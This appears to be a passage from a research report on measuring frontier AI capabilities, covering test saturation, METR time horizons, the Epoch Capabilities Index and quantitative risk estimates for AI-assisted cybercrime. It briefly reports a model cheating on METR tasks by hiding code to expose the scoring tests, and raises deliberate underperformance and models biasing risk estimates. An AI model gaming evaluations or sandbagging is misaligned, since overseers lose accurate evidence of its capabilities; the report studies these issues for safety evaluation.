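Models have designed useless evaluations, which shows that they still fail some tasks that need judgement. But people have to grade such tasks, which is slow, and a model that designs evaluations badly may still be good at hacking. METR also added much longer tasks in its November update, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

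Unsolved problems look more promising because no answer exists for a model to memorise. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. That is strong evidence of capability, but putting an upper bound on capability also requires knowing which problems a model failed to solve. Somebody therefore has to fix the list of problems in advance, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with their 68 conjectures. Failures are also hard to interpret, since a problem may be open because it is extremely difficult or because few people have tried it. Once a solution is public, later models may have been trained on it.

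This approach works well in cybersecurity, where evaluators can ask a model to find unknown flaws in current software and then report them to its maintainers. It is a poor fit for biology because nobody could responsibly publish a list of unsolved problems in weapon design.

More basically, losing the upper bound may be the correct result, because no accurate test will show that a dangerous model is safe. When the remaining tests can't rule out a danger, companies should apply the safeguards for it until better evidence arrives, roughly as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless requests. That interference is justified for a danger on the scale of a pandemic, but harder to justify for lesser harms.

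### When to retire a test

A test should stop counting as evidence that a model is safe well before it becomes saturated. It should lose that role once the best model's score, at the largest budget the attacker could afford, is within the margin of error of the level that would cause concern. Suppose evaluators would worry about a model that completes half of 100 hospital-network tasks. A model that completes 42 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 52%, so the test can no longer rule out the danger. Evaluators can still use the test to compare models until the top scores are too close to separate.

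Work on a replacement has to start well before the current test stops working. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only 14 months, so waiting until models pass half the tasks would probably be too late, and starting when they pass a quarter seems safer. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers set the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark while they are creating it. Setting the rules in advance also makes it harder for a company to drop a test just because its newest model did alarmingly well.

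Before retiring a test, and while older models are still available, evaluators should run it and its replacement on the same models, from at least three generations and at the same budgets, so that they can later link the two scales. They should also test a sample of rewritten questions, vary the token budget, measure whether models recognize that they are being tested, and run at least one realistic trial, then publish those results beside the scores.

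The old test is still worth running occasionally because it is cheap to run and its results are predictable. If a new model does much worse on it than its predecessor, the test harness may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Evaluators should compare total scores, because AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

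## Comparing model generations on one scale

Evaluators can put an old test and its replacement on a single scale by running both on the same models. Models tested on only one of them can then be placed on that scale too. The two most prominent scales of this kind in the debate about AI progress are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which measures models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete.

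### Linking two tests

The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians call it item response theory. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different papers in different years, since 70% on a hard paper may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. The ECI, as Epoch AI explains, gives each model a single number for its capability, C. Each test gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Then:

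- expected score = σ(α(C − D))
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

For example, an old test might have a difficulty of 0 and a new one a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% on the old test has a capability of 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. That capability is one unit below the new test's difficulty, so the model should score σ(−1), or 27%, on the new test. If two later models take only the new test and score 80% and 95%, their capabilities are about 4.4 and 5.9. The formula also gives their expected scores on the old test.

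| Model | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 88% | 27% |
| Second | 4.4 | 98.8% (predicted) | 80% |
| Third | 5.9 | 99.7% (predicted) | 95% |

If each test has 100 questions, the two later models differ by about one question on the old test and by 15 on the new one.

In practice, evaluators don't know the new test's difficulty beforehand, so they infer it from models that have taken both tests, such as the first model here. Without such a model, they couldn't tell whether the new test was harder or the later models were worse.

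One shared model isn't enough if the new test's slope is also unknown. With a slope of 2, the first model's 27% would put the new test's difficulty at 2.5 instead of 3, and the gap between the two later models would be half as large. A second shared model can determine the slope. If it scores 95% on the old test, it should score about 49% on the new one if the slope is 1, and about 71% if the slope is 2.

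The shared models also need mid-range scores on both tests, because a gain of half a percentage point raises a model's estimated capability by 0.02 from a score of 50%, but by 0.7 from a score of 99%. A saturated test is therefore nearly useless for linking to another test.

### Forty benchmarks at once

Epoch AI initially applied this method to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. The method requires little new testing because it mostly uses existing scores, but the faults in those scores carry over, including differences in how testers ran the models.

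The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 is four fifths of GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Calling Astra 11% more capable than GPT-5 would be meaningless, because a different zero would give a different percentage.

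Scores need to be corrected for guessing and faulty questions before the curve can fit them. For an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) subtracts the score expected from guessing, then divides by the range between that score and the highest attainable one. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and errors in the questions limit scores to about 93%, the same correction would turn GPT-4's 86.4% into 90%.

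### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR uses the same S-curve but decides how difficult each task is before any model attempts it. It calculates a model's 50% horizon in roughly these steps (METR, 2026).

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and about a day.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.
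3. Each model attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve to the results: chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)). Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are numbers that METR estimates for the model. Tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less.
5. The 50% horizon is h, because the bracket is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half.

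The formula has the same structure as Epoch AI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR bases it on how long people take, so METR can report its results in hours.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon h was 12 hours and β was about 0.6. The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, so on a 72-minute task, a tenth of the horizon, they were 10^0.6, or about four to one (an 80% chance). The same curve gives a 30% chance on a 48-hour task, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to check this against. Task length is the time a human needs, not how long the model runs.

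Because the time horizon comes from a fitted curve, a model's horizon can fall when its results on easy tasks improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### From 170 tasks to the November 2026 update

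The first version of METR's time-horizon measure, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January 2026 revision, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in the first version, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

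| Model | Horizon, first version | Horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

After METR introduced new tasks, older models looked weaker and newer ones stronger, although none of the models had changed. This cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

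The added long tasks reduced the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate in the first version to 2.3 times in version 1.1. By February, however, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the new set as nearly saturated.

Cheating then made the results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. For example, Sol hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests that would score its work. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs.

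The November 2026 update added longer and harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Small errors in the doubling time change the yearly figure a lot, since doubling every four months would mean eightfold growth and every three months would mean sixteenfold. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

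The 27-hour figure also isn't comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came from the old tasks. Calculating a doubling time from the two figures would give six to eight months, about twice the one METR reports.

METR also included a few tasks that a program can't mark. When models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, though on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Grades like these can show improvement, but METR can't turn them into a time horizon without many more tasks and a clear line between success and failure. The 27-hour figure therefore applies only to work with checkable answers.

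### Which tasks are included

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the publicly available tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. There are so few long tasks that a handful of them, AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well, accounted for nearly all of this 40% drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR believes the scores are genuine.

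The ECI has a similar problem. Astra leads the overall index and scores 170 on a version that covers only mathematics, but it scores 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An index with more software benchmarks and fewer in mathematics could therefore rank Fable 5.1 above Astra.

Both scales rely heavily on subjects in which a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI notes that AI companies can train models directly on such work, so progress may be slower elsewhere. Time horizons may not make sense in some fields. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites a METR study of video-understanding tasks, in which the time a task took people poorly predicted whether models could do it. It also cites Mertens and colleagues, who found much the same across a broad range of paid work.

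High positions on the scales do not guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index. According to Faisal's account of Naam's figures, models' 80% time horizon inside companies is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's comparison with METR's chart converts ECI scores into time horizons, so it combines the errors of both scales.

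### Are the human times right?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the human completion times that METR uses to measure time horizons. In the original study, tasks from METR's main collection had about three successful human timings each. METR recruited the engineers it timed mostly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which gives people a reason to work slowly, though it also offered bonuses for success and speed. METR also found that its own engineers fixed problems in its code 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had hired. Its engineers already knew the code, unlike the outsiders and the models, but an employer choosing between a model and its own staff would care about that difference.

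The usual reply is that such errors affect the level of the curve but not its growth rate. If every recorded time were ten times too long, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach each level a year later than the chart suggests.

Witkin answers that the errors are probably proportionally larger on longer tasks. Experts can't save much time on a task that takes anyone a minute, but they might save most of the time on a long one. Suppose tasks recorded as one hour take an expert an hour, while those recorded as 16 hours take an expert only four. Progress from the first group to the second would then be two doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be twice as long.

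METR has found large errors in the times for individual tasks. It estimates that about 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate is too high. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

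These errors seem to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included. This widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, although Witkin had expected the uncertainty to be enormous. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

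ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If so, those tasks would take a typical engineer longer than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. This is the opposite of Witkin's worry, and data on which engineers were timed on which tasks could help settle both. For now, the growth rate is better supported than any particular horizon, at least for software tasks.

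### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 12 hours. The increase of 6.7 hours was larger than all previous progress combined, but it was a little more than one doubling, which is how METR's chart measures progress. The data can't show which description is right, because that depends on whether an hour or a doubling is the natural unit of ability.

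Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's choice by estimating how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models, then comparing those estimates with how long the tasks take people. If every doubling of human time made tasks harder by the same amount, the relationship would be a straight line on METR's scale. The line is nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond 30 hours.

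The ECI does not measure capability in human time, but the size of its steps depends on the curve assumed to relate capability to test scores. If three models score 50%, 80% and 95% on one test, the logistic curve makes the capability step from 80% to 95% 12% larger than the step from 50% to 80%. A curve based on the normal distribution, which educational testers also use, makes it 5% smaller. Both curves put the three models in the same order.

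Defenders of the scales can reply that most uses don't need perfect units. METR tried many reasonable ways of fitting its data, and most lowered the recent 50% horizons, but generally by less than the margin of error it had already reported. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they found that METR's published horizons, once rescaled, almost exactly match a general ability score based on performance across all the tasks. The published horizons may therefore measure software ability well even where the label in hours is misleading. One reader who answered Witkin argued more crudely that the line's exact values don't matter, only that it is nearly straight.

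That defence is enough for ranking models and noticing that progress is fast, but not for a rule that treats every ten-point gain on the ECI, or every doubling of a time horizon, as the same increase in danger.

### How a general scale can miss a dangerous skill

A hypothetical index is based on 40 equally difficult tests, all with a slope of 1, one of which covers growing pathogens. A model scores 50% on every test. Its successor scores 95% on the pathogen test and still scores 50% on the other 39. The average rises only from 50% to 51.1%, so the general index rises by 0.045 units. An index based on the pathogen test alone would rise by 2.9 units, about 65 times as much. A model that had instead improved by one percentage point on every test would get almost the same general index, though it would be hardly more dangerous than before.

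Something like this may have happened with hacking. On the ECI, Astra is four points above Sol, a fifth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On ExploitBench's newer software flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. If the test's slope is 1, that is the same difference in capability as between scores of 50% and 92%. A steeper slope, which turns small gains in capability into large gains in score, could explain some of the difference. But anyone watching only the ECI would have seen an ordinary new release.

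Danger can also rise sharply when ability improves evenly. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model must get every one right without retrying. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, the whole attack works 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it works 60% of the time.

Evaluators could use the index itself to detect an uneven jump with little extra work. In the example with 40 tests, the formula predicts that the successor will score 51% on the pathogen test, so its actual score of 95% should stand out. Epoch AI and others could publish the tests on which each new model most exceeded its predicted score. This wouldn't reveal a jump in a skill that none of the tests cover.

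### What a scale for one danger needs

Epoch AI's mathematics index is an example of a narrower scale. It combines results on individual questions from several benchmarks, ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath Tier 4, and estimates each question's difficulty and slope. A hacking scale could do the same with tasks ranging from simple puzzles to the simulated hospital network. It would need some tasks older models can pass and some the best models still fail.

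A single scale would also require the same models to take the different tests. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run private hacking tests on only their own models, nobody can link the results. An outside body such as AISI could run a shared set of tasks on all three companies' models, old and new, using equal token budgets and versions that don't refuse.

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask of any scale that takes its units from outside the tests, as METR's does. Do the test tasks resemble real ones? Is one number enough to describe a model's ability, and one enough to describe a task's difficulty? Does the outside measure mean the same thing for every task? Does it predict which tasks models fail? Do equal steps on it correspond to equal steps in difficulty?

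Human time may pass these checks for hacking, where AISI already uses it. But it could fail the second if a model is excellent at finding flaws and poor at staying hidden inside a network. Evaluators would then need a separate scale for each skill.

The time a person needs to do a task would be a bad measure of its difficulty in biology. A culture may take a week to grow while the scientist does almost nothing, and the hardest decision in the project may take ten minutes. The amount of training people need before they can do a task would probably be a better measure. Evaluators could say, for example, that a model does as well as a second-year doctoral student on half the steps in growing a virus. They could publish that result without revealing the steps, but they would first have to find enough biologists at each level of training to attempt the tasks.

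## Estimating expected harm from capability

A capability scale can show that a new model is much better at hacking than the last one, but regulators also need to know how much more harm to expect. Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of rare disasters from technical evidence since the 1970s, and researchers are now adapting their methods to AI.

### Core damage as a common measure

A nuclear plant has thousands of parts that can fail, but in nearly all serious reactor accidents, the fuel would first overheat and damage the reactor core. Engineers therefore estimate the core damage frequency, the expected number of such events per year of running one reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works with a goal of no more than about one event in 10,000 reactor-years, or about one a century across 100 reactors.

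Engineers have used this measure for several generations of reactors because core damage means much the same thing in a 1970s plant as in a new one with different pumps and controls. It does not measure harm directly, because little radiation escapes if the containment building holds. Engineers therefore estimate releases and deaths in later steps.

Engineers combine two kinds of diagram to calculate the frequency. An event tree starts with a fault and branches forwards according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND if all must happen and with OR if any one is enough.

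Suppose a nuclear plant loses grid power once every ten years and has two diesel generators for emergency power. Each generator has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down independently, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that contaminated fuel stops both. The fault tree adds the 1 in 10,000 chance of two separate breakdowns to the 1 in 2,000 chance of bad fuel, for a total of 0.06%. If operators then have a 20% chance of failing to restore power in time, the event tree gives 0.1 × 0.0006 × 0.2, or one core damage event in about 83,000 reactor-years. Bad fuel accounts for five sixths of this risk, so a third generator running on the same fuel would hardly help.

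The first large-scale use of these diagrams was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. They had to estimate the frequency of an accident that had never happened. Wellock explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen planned to add up the probabilities of a vast number of chains of component failures, using a growing record of how real components had performed. According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials wanted the results to prove that reactors were safe.

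The study's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the data justified. Critics attacked it, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but not the way the study had used it. The NRC recounts that the reviewers criticised "indefensible" calculations and the summary's "soothing tones". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the power industry's research institute, replied that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

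In a January 1979 statement, the NRC accepted the need for caution but supported wider use of the method (NRC, 1979). Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is somewhat worse than the US goal, and the three at Fukushima all followed the same tsunami.

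### What reactors have that AI lacks

The nuclear method depends on engineers being able to list the ways a plant can fail. Slow changes in plant design also help, because a decade of data on a valve still applies the following year. Aviation has similar advantages. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US rule that failures which prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

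AI meets these conditions poorly. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose models can fail in ways nobody has listed, that their abilities can change suddenly, and that the harm depends on what people do with them. Unlike a valve, a ransomware gang looks for ways around the safety system. If hospitals block one kind of attack, the gang will try another, and last year's success rate will no longer apply.

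AI also has no equivalent of core damage in a nuclear reactor. An engineered pathogen, a ransomware attack and a model that escapes its developer's control have no intermediate event in common, so analysts have to model each route to harm separately and compare the results in dollars or deaths.

### From attempts to added harm

The calculation for each route is simple:

- expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success
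- added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Suppose 50 gangs each attack four hospitals a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose that with AI, 60 gangs each attack six hospitals a year, 8% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $11 million. The expected harm is now about $317 million a year, so AI has added $217 million. The harm more than tripled, although none of the four quantities rose by more than 60%.

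Murray and colleagues set out six steps for filling in the formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining the method's example lists of attackers, targets and means of attack gives 560 possibilities, so analysts keep the plausible ones that best represent the rest.
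2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using crime data, case studies and expert review. To check the review, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that stand in for what AI contributes.
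5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Draw a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiply the values, and repeat many times. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, and it gives a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The main cause of the rise differed by scenario.

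### Three tests for an indicator

Murray and colleagues require an indicator to meet three criteria. It must be unsaturated, meaning that models don't already score near its maximum. Other researchers must have accepted it as a sound measure, as shown by citations and public leaderboards. Its tasks must also be relevant to the risk, which experts in the field check before anyone uses the indicator to make estimates.

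As models improve, it is hard for a benchmark to keep passing the first test. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, when the best model solved about 55% of them. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as saturated. A risk model that relies on Cybench would give the same expected harm for every AI model that solves all the puzzles.

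The table gives Anterola and colleagues' verdicts on four cyber indicators.

| Indicator | Unsaturated? | Validated by others? | Relevant to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | No, about 93% | Yes | Partly; puzzles are not whole attacks |
| BountyBench, real flaws that earned rewards | Yes, about 11% at most | Yes | Moderately; covers one phase of an attack |
| CyberGym, 1,507 known software flaws | Yes, about 20% | Partly | Highly |
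| 32-step network range | Yes, as of April 2026 | AISI has repeated it, but nobody independent has | Highly; covers a whole attack |

The CyberGym figure is for the full set. On a subset, in its own harness, OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

### The 32-step network range

Anterola and colleagues' preferred indicator is a simulated corporate network in which a model must complete 32 steps to take control. Each model below except GPT-4o had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

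| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed would have given earlier warning than the number of full attacks, since Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the network. But the number of full attacks at least roughly distinguishes the last two models, which the average doesn't. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's six successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and an earlier round of testing found only three successes in ten. A tenfold increase in the token budget improved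 results by up to 59%.

This series ends with the models of April 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, so the range may now be saturated as well.

### Asking the experts

Nobody can directly observe how much a model with a given test score would help a ransomware gang, so the fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts imagined a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their answers online, then revised them separately. Each expert made 50 such estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small firms.

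The experts disagreed most about quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which they had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every task. Some experts reported wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, but for others the two were almost unrelated.

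Disagreement has a large effect on expected harm because a few high estimates can dominate an average. If eight experts put the harm at $100 million and a ninth puts it at $5 billion, the average is $644 million, more than six times the other eight experts' estimate. In the ransomware study, the human experts' average was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

The human panel covered only that one scenario, so Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts and make estimates for all nine. On the panel's scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but its estimates of other quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences could change the estimated increase in total harm by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, Claude's estimates implied that AI reduced the harm, partly because its ranges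 were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

Jackson and colleagues note that using a model to judge the danger of models is also circular. A more capable model might also deliberately bias its answers. These are good reasons to keep people in the process, even though a single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

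Larger panels are possible if the questions are broader. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe various AI harms would be over five years, with and without practical extra safeguards. Broad questions let experts allow for routes to harm that no analyst has written down, but they make it harder to find out which step two experts disagree about.

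### The $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues used the formula to estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add each year if anyone could use it through a public service. Their baseline is $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime without AI, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower limit.

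They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, which the table groups by the attackers' skill. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of the new ones succeed, the same share as in the network range. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

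| Attacks | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI under public access |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill: phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled gangs: ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| Elite and state-level attackers | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

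Nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks. In this calculation, a typical successful phishing attack costs only $10,000, but AI adds 16 million attempts.

The release condition, meaning who can use the model and how, then scales these figures. Public access has a multiplier of 1, and open weights have a multiplier of 2 because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Restricting access to vetted customers cuts low-skill attackers' exposure to between 0.1% and 0.5%, but cuts elite attackers' exposure only to between 4.5% and 9%, because they can pose as legitimate customers.

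| Release condition | Added harm per year | Range across the baseline interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

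Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as their point of comparison. They take the figure from California's SB 53, although that law applies it to a single incident. To stay below that amount, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access. The limit would be 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.74% with the highest.

Exposure here is weighted by harm, so a company that refused 98.5% of applicants would still miss the target if the few it accepted included the most damaging gangs. In this calculation, skilled gangs account for about a quarter of the added harm under public access, but about half when only vetted customers have the model.

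### What is measured and what is assumed

The only part of the calculation based on measurements of AI is the success rate in the network range. The $500 billion comes from surveys and spending data, scaled up to the whole world. Anterola and colleagues chose nearly everything else themselves, including how many attempts AI adds, how often the low-skill ones succeed and how much each release condition reduces exposure. They also chose the ten types of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. They say that the large share for low-skill attacks is a modelling choice, not a finding.

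The measured part has little effect on the total. The estimated added harm is $67.9 billion for a model that completes six of ten attacks in the range, $55.9 billion for one that completes two, and $49.9 billion for one that completes none. The last figure is still high because the figures for low-skill attacks don't depend on the range. The calculation would therefore give nearly $50 billion for GPT-4o too, unless someone lowered the low-skill figures by judgement. A better version would need a separate indicator for phishing and fraud, which account for much of the harm.

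Even the link between the range and real attacks is doubtful. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate of skilled attacks by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps, mostly using values from the ransomware study, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. At that rate, the skilled gangs' share of the added harm would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

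The total also counts only harm from extra attempts and leaves out any improvement in the results of existing criminals, who can use AI too. If existing attempts by low-skill and skilled attackers succeeded as often as the new ones, the total would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion.

Despite all this, the estimate supports the rough conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm. With the central baseline, the added harm would have to be about 68 times smaller to fall below that amount. The result for vetted customers is much less certain because it depends on exposure figures that nobody has measured. Auditors would need to find out how often criminals pass identity checks, take over approved accounts or get around the model's refusals.

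### Adding AI-aided defence

The $67.9 billion is gross harm, calculated as if AI gave defenders no help. Anterola and colleagues test this assumption by letting defensive AI cancel part of the added harm from low-skill attacks. They expect defensive AI to help most against these attacks because email providers already filter phishing on a huge scale, but they describe this as their own judgement.

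| Share of added low-skill harm that defence cancels | Added harm that remains |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

Even full cancellation leaves far more than $1 billion, but this test is too narrow because a better phishing filter also stops attacks that criminals would have made without AI. If defensive AI cut the original $500 billion by 13.6%, it would save $67.9 billion and cancel the whole increase. Nobody has shown whether AI helps defenders that much, so the calculation can't establish whether a model like Mythos Preview raises or lowers the total harm from cybercrime.

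Release conditions also affect how much harm defenders can prevent. Restricting a model to vetted customers keeps it from most criminals, but also from small hospitals that could have used it to find their own security weaknesses. A full estimate would subtract the harm that defenders prevent under each release condition. For companies deciding on a release, this adjustment matters more than a more precise estimate of gross harm.

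### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but declined to produce a figure. In cybersecurity, analysts can at least compare each part of the formula with records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm a successful one causes.

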